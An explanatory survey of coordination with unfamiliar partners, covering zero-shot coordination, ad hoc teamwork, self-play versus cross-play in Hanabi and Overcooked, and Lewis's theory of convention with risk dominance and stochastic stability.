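# Coordinating with unfamiliar partners: zero-shot coordination, conventions and ad hoc teamwork

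## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Coordination with unfamiliar partners is the problem of working well with someone whose habits one does not know, when both sides want the same outcome. People often do this. Strangers who see a cyclist fall must decide who phones for an ambulance and who checks the victim's breathing, and footballers join pick-up games in countries whose language they do not speak. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) use both examples in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* to argue that robots and software agents will need the same skill, because different groups will have programmed them at different times without knowing that they would have to work together. The subject draws on game theory and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can.

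### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, without talking or seeing the other's choice. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers look alike and have no numbers on them, so neither player can do better than to pull one at random. The two choices match with probability 1/10, so the expected payoff is 0.1.

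If the payoff of one lever drops to 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, players who go for the largest payoff will pull one of the nine. Two such players match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its payoff, so two players can both find it without labels. If both pull it, they get 0.9 every time, roughly eight times as much.

Suppose the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. Then the 0.9 lever yields $0.9q$ on average and any other lever yields $(1-q)/9$. The two are equal at $q = 1/9.1$, so a player who thinks the stranger has more than an 11% chance of picking the 0.9 lever should pick it too.

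Numbers painted on the levers would change the problem, since people may find one number more obvious than the rest. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out such labels, so their players can rely only on the structure of the game.

### Why equilibrium is not enough

The lever game is a coordination game, meaning a game in which the players gain by making matching choices and more than one match is stable. The usual notion of stability is the Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Write $u(a_1, a_2)$ for the payoff that both players receive when the first chooses $a_1$ and the second $a_2$. The pair $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

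$$u(a_1^*, a_2^*) \ge u(a_1, a_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u(a_1^*, a_2^*) \ge u(a_1^*, a_2)$$

for every alternative $a_1$ and $a_2$.

All ten matched pairs pass this test, including the pair at 0.9, because a player who switches levers alone gets 0. The test is also passed when both players choose at random among the other nine levers. Against a partner who does this, each of the nine yields 1/9 on average and the 0.9 lever yields nothing, so neither player can gain by switching. The condition therefore rules out very little, and two players who both know every equilibrium can still pull different levers.

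In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, it hardly matters whether both players choose the same equilibrium. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so the players can follow different ones without either ending up worse off. But when players share a reward, following different equilibria may earn them nothing.

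### Policies and partial information

Most joint tasks last for many steps, and each participant sees only part of what is going on. The standard model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At any moment the world is in some state. Each agent gets its own observation, which may leave out much of that state, and picks an action. The actions together, perhaps with some element of chance, determine the next state, and the whole team receives a single reward. In symbols, with small changes from the notation of Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple

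$$D = (N, S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, b_0, T).$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of states, and $A_i$ and $\Omega_i$ are the sets of actions and observations available to agent $i$. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the shared reward. $O$ gives the probability of each set of observations, $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $T$ is the last step. The lever game is a very small Dec-POMDP, with one state, ten actions for each player, no observations and a single step.

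A policy is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, after each history of what it has seen and done. If $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s history of actions and observations so far, its policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$, the probability that it takes action $a_i$ next. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use a narrower definition without chance, in which each history of observations leads to one fixed action. For two players, the expected return of a pair of policies is

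$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the total reward that the pair collects on average. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.)

A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or mixture of partners. With a single partner who follows $\pi_2$, it is

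$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

and with a mixture $\mu$ of possible partners one maximises the average of $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ over $\mu$ instead. A Nash equilibrium in policies is then a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other. In lecture slides on games where every player has their own reward, Poupart (2026) writes the same kind of inequality once for each player and each state. A shared reward makes the players' inequalities refer to one common value.

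Finding the best pair of policies is hard even for a single planner who designs every agent. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, with two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given total reward within a limited number of steps is complete for the class nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the problem in general, although such algorithms exist for a single agent who sees the full state. Strangers face the added difficulty that no planner gives each of them its part of a joint policy.

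### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play is training in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The training program controls every seat and searches for

$$(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

so that one run produces both halves of a matching pair. Suppose a laboratory trains $n$ times, and run $k$ ends with the pair $(\pi_1^{(k)}, \pi_2^{(k)})$. The self-play score of run $k$ is the return with the partner from the same run:

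$$\mathrm{SP}_k = J(\pi_1^{(k)}, \pi_2^{(k)}).$$

Cross-play means pairing agents that were trained separately, and also the score they then get. For the first player from run $k$ and the second from a different run $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{XP}_{k,l} = J(\pi_1^{(k)}, \pi_2^{(l)}), \qquad k \ne l.$$

Researchers usually give one figure for a method, the average over all such pairs:

$$\mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k \ne l} J(\pi_1^{(k)}, \pi_2^{(l)}).$$

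A cross-play score is called an inter-seed cross-play score if the runs use the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed, the number that initializes the program's random choices.

In the lever game with the odd lever, agents that succeed in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. If each of the nine is equally likely, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is 1/9. A gap like this is the usual sign that self-play agents fail with strangers. Hu and colleagues note that the 0.9 lever is the only one that an algorithm built to maximise the self-play score would never choose.

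### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

There are two established ways to pose the problem of the unfamiliar partner, and they differ in who is open to design.

Hu and colleagues imagine several AI designers who build their agents separately. The agents will have to cooperate in games that nobody can specify in advance, and the designers may agree only on a learning rule, a procedure that takes a game and returns a policy. Which rule should they pick? The practical case they have in mind is self-driving cars from different firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. Zero-shot coordination is this problem of finding a general training method whose separately trained agents cooperate well at their first meeting. Treutlein and colleagues spell out the test. Each designer trains a full team with the agreed method and throws away all but one agent, and the agents that remain play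 one episode together. If $L$ is the method and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the results of two independent runs on the game $D$, the designers want $L$ to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, \pi' \sim L(D)}\left[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2)\right]$$

as large as possible. That is the method's expected cross-play score.

Without some restriction, the designers could cheat by agreeing on a method that includes the instruction "pull the first lever on the list". Hu and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the designers share no labels for states, actions or observations. Treutlein and colleagues think this assumption leaves a loophole, because a method can still break ties in an arbitrary way that every designer copies. They would let designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. Their restriction is informal, and the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is not obvious.

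Ad hoc teamwork, the older problem, is to build one agent that can join teammates it did not choose and cannot change, such as old programs or someone else's work. Stone and colleagues propose a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester draws a task and then, from a pool of possible teammates, a team that can do the task to a minimum standard. The tester replaces one randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn and measures how well the team does. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player for that pool and that range of tasks. Treutlein and colleagues observe that ad hoc teamwork amounts to learning a best response to a distribution of partners.

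The lever game shows how the two problems differ. If the pool consists of self-play agents that have each settled at random on one of the nine levers that pay 1, the best response is to pull one of those nine as well, for an expected payoff of 0.11, because no agent in the pool pulls the 0.9 lever. A zero-shot method is used to train both players, so it can get both to pull the 0.9 lever. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues propose, does this by training each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner.

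| The agent pulls | Partner trained by self-play | Partner that picks the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| one of the nine levers at random | 0.11 | 0 |
| the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

So an agent that is good at zero-shot coordination can be a useless ad hoc teammate, and vice versa. A designer should choose between the two goals based on whether the partners' designers are working on the same problem.

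Ad hoc teamwork also tends to allow time to learn about the partner, which a single pull does not. Suppose the same pair pulls ten times, and each sees the other's lever after every pull. If the partner never switches levers, a newcomer who starts on one of the nine and then copies the partner's last lever loses at most the first round, and can expect about 9.1 points out of 10. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two settings on this basis, since pure zero-shot coordination allows no time to update the policy fixed in training. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a policy can include instructions for reacting to the partner's actions, and Treutlein and colleagues note that good zero-shot policies often set up a convention within an episode.

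### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the experimental work uses two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see each other's cards but never their own (Bard and colleagues give the full rules). The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each, or four if there are more than three players, and try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one. A team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not come next in its stack. The game ends when all five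 stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when everyone has had one last turn after the last card is drawn. Each card in a stack is worth a point, up to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses its third life scores 0, but many researchers let it keep its points, so a team that fails with 18 cards in its stacks may score 0 in one paper and 18 in another. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls the score under the published rules the strict score.

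Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify fully all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore infer more from a hint than its grounded content, which is the information it conveys under the rules alone. A player told only that one of their cards is red may guess that it is playable, because their partner had little other reason to mention it. The guess works only if the partner meant the hint that way. In one equilibrium, nobody tries to communicate and everybody ignores hints, so no player can improve the outcome by starting to signal alone.

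Overcooked is a video game about cooking under time pressure. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that researchers use. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for instance to pick up an onion. The paper uses five kitchens. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide, and in Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for a different part of the work. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither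 cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round, and in Coordination Ring the cooks have to get past each other on a loop. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses a variant with tomato soup.

Both cooks in these kitchens can see the onions, the pots and each other, whereas Hanabi players cannot see their own cards. But neither cook knows the other's policy. On the loop, they stay out of each other's way if they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but meet head-on if they go in opposite directions.

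## Why conventions learned in self-play fail with strangers

In the lever game, a self-play agent settles on one of the nine equal levers purely by chance. Signals get their meanings the same way. Two copies of an agent that train together need a signal to mean something, but several meanings would work equally well, so accidents early in training determine which one they adopt.

### How a chance success becomes a code

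The simplest case has two states of the world, two messages and two acts. A sender sees the state and picks a message. A receiver sees only the message and picks an act, and both score a point if the act fits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that two codes work perfectly here. Message 0 can stand for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, or the other way round. The paper describes the learning with urns. The sender has an urn of balls naming messages for each state, and the receiver has an urn of balls naming acts for each message. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the message or performs the act named on it. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

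Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In state 0, the sender draws message 1 and the receiver draws act 0, both by chance. They score, so each adds another ball of the kind they drew. The next time state 0 comes up, the sender picks message 1 with probability 2/3 and the receiver answers it with act 0 with probability 2/3, so the probability of this combination has risen from 1/4 to 4/9. The first success also affects state 1, where the right act is act 1. The receiver now chooses act 1 a third of the time after message 1 but still half the time after message 0. Message 0 therefore succeeds more often in state 1, and the sender adds balls for it faster there. If the early lead holds, that one chance success leads the pair to a complete code, with message 1 for state 0 and message 0 for state 1.

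A second training run may begin with different chance events and end with the opposite code. A sender from the first run and a receiver from the second will then get every round wrong, while guessing would give them an expected score of 1/2. If each code is equally likely, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is 1/2, so on average training does no better than guessing when the partner is a stranger.

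### Colour codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, neural networks replace the urns, but the process is much the same. Early in training, one copy of the agent might hint red, and the other might play its newest card, which happens to be playable. The point they earn makes the first copy more likely to hint red when its partner's newest card is playable, and the second more likely to play its newest card after a red hint. Both copies often share one network, so each game trains it both to give the hint and to respond to it.

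In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) found this code in an agent that averaged 24.17 points out of 25 in two-player self-play, a record at the time. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner next played its newest card in over 80% of cases. Roughly 40% of the information came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card". The rules treat all five colours alike, so there are ten possible pairs. If separate runs chose their pair at random, two runs would agree one time in ten.

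The Bayesian Action Decoder works because each player knows the other's plan. Before every move, both players derive the same plan from public information. The plan gives the acting player's move for each set of cards that player might see. After the move, the partner can rule out every hand for which the plan gives a different move. With a stranger who follows a different plan, the same reasoning would rule out the wrong hands.

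Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cheaper way to make actions readable. Learners have to explore, and exploration garbles their signals. Suppose a partner acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, choosing among $|U|$ actions, and otherwise takes its preferred action $u^*(h)$, where $h$ is the history of the game, including the hidden cards. An observer who starts with belief $B(h)$ and sees action $u$ should then update to

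$$P(h \mid u) \propto \left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{u^*(h) = u\} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}\right] B(h),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the second term, the observer can't rule out histories in which the partner would never have chosen $u$ on purpose. The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, gets rid of that term during training by also showing each agent the move its partner would have made without exploring. After training the agents stop exploring, so the two moves coincide and the extra information is no longer needed. SAD set new self-play records for learned agents with two to five players. It did so by making it easier for training partners to read meaning into each other's moves, and nothing in the method pushes separate runs towards the same meaning.

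### What happens in cross-play

Bard and colleagues compared separate runs of an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy together with an estimate of the score to come. Runs with similar scores had learned very different conventions. In one, a hint of any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card about 40% of the time. In another, the different colours showed which card to play. Bard and colleagues then took the ten best runs, added an agent from a second algorithm called Rainbow, and paired them all with each other. Every agent scored 20 or more with its own copy. In mixed pairs the scores fell sharply, and some agents got essentially nothing with anyone else. (These are strict scores, which make failures look worse.)

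Rainbow agents from different runs, however, learned nearly the same strategy. They mostly hinted ranks, usually to mean that the newest card was playable, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had particular meanings. They suspect this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it fewer strategies to choose from. Its runs may also in effect start from the same point, because the agents lose all their early games and so learn to expect about zero from every move. But the best two-player Rainbow agent scored lower in self-play than the best actor-critic agent, 20.64 against 22.73.

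SAD's failure is the best-known example. Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD models, which averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. To find out why, the researchers took the model with the best cross-play score and its worst partner, and tabulated how each responded to hints over 1,000 games of self-play. One model hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". When the two play together, a hint to discard a useless card therefore makes the partner play a different card, perhaps one it knows nothing about. If that card doesn't fit, the team loses the card and a life.

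The 2.52 score comes from models with four network designs and three seeds each, so it does not isolate the effect of seed. Differences in seed alone may do much less harm. A self-play model that Hu and colleagues picked for its cross-play results scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with models that differed only in seed. A small change to training also made a large difference. When the 12 SAD models were given the extra task of predicting whether a card was playable, their cross-play score rose to 17.65, while their self-play score barely moved, from 23.97 to 24.09. (Other-play raised cross-play to 15.32 without the extra task.) The self-play scores did not show which set of models would work better with strangers.

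More recent work suggests that ordinary self-play can avoid the collapse, at least in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, studied the entropy bonus, a term that many learning algorithms add to keep an agent's choices random for longer. Their example is a one-step game with the payoffs

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

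With a small bonus, a run settles on the first or second action and earns 2 in self-play, but agents from two runs that settled on different actions earn −2 when paired. A large enough bonus cancels any lead that one of these actions gains by chance. The two then stay equally likely, so each is worth less than the safe third action. An agent that always takes its most likely action after training will therefore earn 1 with any partner from another run.

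Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this kind of learning, a sufficiently large bonus leads every run to the same policy. In full Hanabi, a standard algorithm called independent PPO scored nearly the same in self-play and in cross-play between seeds with an entropy coefficient of 0.05. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) used the same algorithm with a coefficient of 0.001 in a smaller Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, and cross-play scores fell drastically. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. A large bonus doesn't always help, either. In Yokai, another cooperative test environment, a bonus strong enough to make all runs agree led them to an extremely poor policy.

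Whether self-play agents fail with strangers also depends on the task. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents trained in self-play from five random seeds did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

### Unfamiliar states

Two agents can also fail together without having conflicting conventions. Bard and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to pair their actor-critic agents with SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program written on the assumption that its partners follow its rules. SmartBot crashed every time because the learned agents made moves that its programmer had assumed nobody would make.

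Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, isolate the problem in what they call the Button Game. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on and has to name the pet. They both get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. If Alice presses button $a$, counting from 0, the bulb that lights up is number

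$$2a + p, \qquad p = 0 \text{ for a cat and } 1 \text{ for a dog}.$$

An even bulb always means a cat and an odd one always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses, so she and Bob don't need to agree on what the bulbs mean.

Yet players from ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners and failed with partners from other pairs. An Alice who has settled on button 0 only ever lights bulbs 0 and 1, so her Bob gets little practice with the rest. When a different Alice sees a dog and presses button 3, bulb 7 comes on, and that Bob's answer is more or less arbitrary. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw all the bulbs in training and got a perfect score with every Alice.

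### The state-coverage test in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked agents had the same weakness. They tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that leaving plates on several counters stopped the agents from making progress, even in Cramped Room. The agents could still do every step needed to make soup, but they stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down.

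To test the idea, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with extra starting states. For the second group, they let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state of these games, and then trained each agent with a copy of itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. They did this ten times during training, and both groups got the same total amount of practice. No two different agents trained together, so they couldn't develop a shared code through joint rewards. The agents only got used to the situations that other pairings produce.

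| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, extra states | Cross-play, extra states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores to begin with. In Forced Coordination, cross-play rose from 138 to 193 and the gap nearly vanished. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 59 to 140, or from 36% to 76% of the self-play score, and no pairing failed completely any more.

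Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from poor state coverage, meaning that the agents have practised in too few of the situations they later face. That seems right for Forced Coordination, but gaps of 44 points in Counter Circuit and 71 in Coordination Ring still need explaining. Some of the 71-point gap may come from differences in skill, since a few agents found much faster strategies and scored around 300 in self-play. Some may come from a clash between two ways of using the loop. The test runs were also not fully independent, because all ten agents drew on the same pool of saved states, and a detail such as an onion left on a particular counter reveals something about another agent's habits. This matters little for diagnosing the gap, but designers who share only a training method could not use the procedure.

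The result led Gessler and colleagues to reject the original Overcooked as a test of zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has information that the other needs, and most of the kitchens allow only a few high-scoring strategies. A training method can therefore raise its cross-play score just by exposing agents to more situations, without addressing conventions. Their replacement, OvercookedV2, hides some information from one cook.

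### Telling the two causes apart

A low cross-play score does not distinguish between the causes of failure. One way to separate them is to train a best response to the partners from all the runs and measure its average score, $V$. In the Button Game, with the ten Alices as partners, $V$ is 10, the same as a perfect self-play score, so the failures there come only from a lack of practice. In the signalling game, if half the receivers use each code, $V$ is 1/2 and the self-play score is 1, because no sender can satisfy both kinds of receiver, however many situations it has practised in. $V$ is harder to interpret in long games, such as the ten-round lever game, where a policy can watch its partner and then adapt.

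A second test is to add starting states to training. If cross-play scores recover, as they did in Forced Coordination, poor coverage was the main problem. They did not recover in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the order. The cross-play score there was −16 with the added starting states, compared with −12 for ordinary self-play.

Researchers can also look for the conventions themselves, as Hu and colleagues did with their table of hints and responses. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, use a measure that doesn't require a change of partner. For each card a Hanabi player plays, they calculate the exact probability that it fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They subtract the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities to get the convention gap. A positive gap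 suggests that players are getting more out of hints than the literal content, although a partner who prefers to hint playable cards will also produce a positive gap.

Fukushima and Puphal also took agents trained to interpret their partners' hints and blocked the plays with the largest gaps. Blocking one kind of play lowered the score only slightly, partly because the agents conveyed the same meaning through other plays. Blocking several kinds at once lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77-point total from blocking each kind separately. A code like this is spread over many hints and responses, so correcting a single misunderstood hint is unlikely to make two strangers compatible.

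## What conventions are and how repeated play creates them

The colour codes that self-play agents develop in Hanabi are conventions in the loose sense that other codes would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter definition in *Convention* (1969), and most later discussion starts from it. Lewis wanted to explain how words can have conventional meanings when nobody met to agree on them, and he based his explanation on the theory of coordination games.

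### The cut-off telephone call

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. Both parties wanted to go on talking, but one had to ring back while the other waited. If both dialled, both got a busy signal. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original caller rang back. The rule lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped.

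Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity $R$ in how the members of a population $P$ behave in a recurrent situation $S$. Here $P$ is the people of Oberlin, $S$ is a dropped call, and $R$ is the rule that the original caller rings back and the other person waits. $R$ is a convention if five conditions hold in every instance of $S$:

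1. Everyone conforms to $R$. (Lewis later allows for occasional exceptions.)
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. The person who waits does so because they expect the phone to ring.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Both people care much more about being reconnected than about who pays for the second call.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one do. If the original caller is dialling, both people want the other one to wait. A Nash equilibrium requires less, namely that the person who is waiting would not gain by dialling.
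5. There is some other regularity $R'$, incompatible with $R$, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if all but one followed it. In Oberlin the person who received the call could have rung back, or the older of the two.

These conditions must also be common knowledge in $P$: everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

When a call drops, one person rings back and the other waits, yet both follow one rule, "ring back if and only if you made the call". Lewis points out that whether people "do the same" depends on how one describes their actions. This means a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday, and Ann rang back when the line went dead. Today Bob rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's success fits both "Ann rings back" and "the original caller rings back", but today Ann should ring under the first rule and Bob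 under the second. Lewis thinks people still manage to coordinate because they mostly notice the same analogies, and because a longer list of precedents usually leaves only one natural rule that fits them all.

### Are common knowledge and an alternative necessary?

Ken Binmore and Richard Moore are among the philosophers who reject the common-knowledge condition. The condition is attractive because it gives people reasons to conform. Ann has reason to ring back if she expects Bob to wait, and she can expect him to wait if she thinks he expects her to ring. Each further level of expectation adds another reason for the same action. But Lewis says that people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level. Young (1993) shows in *The Evolution of Conventions* that a group can learn to play a coordination game without any common knowledge, if its members choose good replies to what they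 have seen others do. The players with urns in the signalling game also developed a code without having any expectations.

So a regularity can arise and last without common knowledge. A definition of "convention" could still require common knowledge, but it would exclude the codes of self-play agents. Researchers who study these agents use the word in a weaker sense, without that requirement.

The objection to the fifth condition comes from Seumas Miller and relies on the stag hunt, a game based on a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs that Bokrantz uses in an essay on Young's model, with the row player's payoff first:

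| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Miller's version, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other person does, and so doesn't prefer that the other hunt hares too. Hare hunting therefore fails Lewis's fourth condition. Stag hunting then has no conventional alternative, so it fails the fifth. Miller thinks people who regularly hunt stags together do have a convention, and concludes that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative.

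Yet Lewis says in the same book that catching rabbits separately is a convention. He is using an earlier, rougher definition, which requires only that nobody would have been better off if any one person had acted differently. If hare hunters don't care what the others do, hare hunting meets this definition but not the later one, which requires them to prefer that others hunt hare too. With the payoffs in the table, hare hunting meets neither, because a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2 when the other hunts stag. Whether stag hunting counts as a convention therefore depends on whether hare hunters want others to hunt hare. This is a strange condition, and it gives Miller's objection some force.

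Tyler Burge makes a milder criticism. He imagines an isolated people who believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thinks their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another with about as much effort. On this view, an alternative has to exist, but nobody needs to know about it. Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, measured by how likely a given outcome was to emerge. Her account fits the Hanabi results, where one algorithm's runs reached very different conventions and Rainbow's runs reached nearly the same one.

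### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and Lewis's definition doesn't determine which one people will reach. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to answer this using the payoffs. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players hunt stag, because each gets 4 instead of 2. Harsanyi and Selten argued that players "should not have any trouble coordinating their expectations" on such an equilibrium (quoted in Mailath's *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, 1998).

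But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, then stag yields $4p$ on average and hare yields $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Stag is better only if

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets $p$ to 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players choose the action that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Harsanyi and Selten's general test for two-by-two games multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The product is $(4-3)^2 = 1$ for stag and $(2-0)^2 = 4$ for hare, so hare hunting is risk dominant.

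Risk can matter just as much when the players share every reward, as they do in Hanabi. In one of Lewis's examples, both players get 3 if they both choose their first option and 1 if they both choose their second. If the row player chooses the first and the column player the second, both lose 26. If they mismatch the other way, both get 0. The row player should choose the first option only if more than 90% confident that the partner will too. At 80% confidence, the first option yields $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 26 = -2.8$ on average, and the second yields 0.2.

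Neither criterion helps when the equilibria are exactly alike. If two friends want to meet at one of two equally good restaurants, Harsanyi and Selten's theory has each of them pick one at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this cannot explain why people so often do better than chance. People must be relying on something besides the payoffs, either what stands out to both of them or what they have experienced before.

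### Stochastic stability

Young studied what experience does in a large population. In each period a few players, drawn at random, look at a sample of what others have done in the past and choose the best reply to it. In coordination games this process almost surely settles into a pure equilibrium, and chance decides which. Young then lets players sometimes experiment or make mistakes. Every so often the mistakes pile up and push society from one convention to another. If $\mu_\varepsilon(s)$ is the share of time that society spends in state $s$ over the long run when players err with probability $\varepsilon$, then $s$ is stochastically stable if

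$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu_\varepsilon(s) > 0.$$

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added mistakes to individual choices in a similar way. In two-by-two coordination games, both approaches favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

For example, suppose ten hunters play the stag hunt above repeatedly. Each chooses the best reply to the proportions of the previous round, their own choice included, but takes the wrong action by mistake 5% of the time. Hunting stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the group did so in the previous round. A stag convention therefore ends when at least four hunters make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 970 rounds. A hare convention ends only when at least seven do, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hares, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted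 stag.

This result has limits. *The Evolution of Conventions* notes that stochastic stability and risk dominance can select different conventions in larger games. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) raises two more problems from earlier work. Glenn Ellison found that the wait for a switch can be extremely long. With 100 hunters instead of ten, a stag convention ends only when 34 of them err at once, which at the same error rate takes something like $10^{19}$ rounds. The group's starting point then matters far more than the long-run prediction. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved that any stable state can be selected under suitable error rates, so the prediction is only reliable if we know how people make mistakes. For example, if the ten hunters tried for a stag a quarter of the time under the hare convention and still erred only 5% of the time under the stag convention, they would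 spend about three quarters of their rounds under the stag convention.

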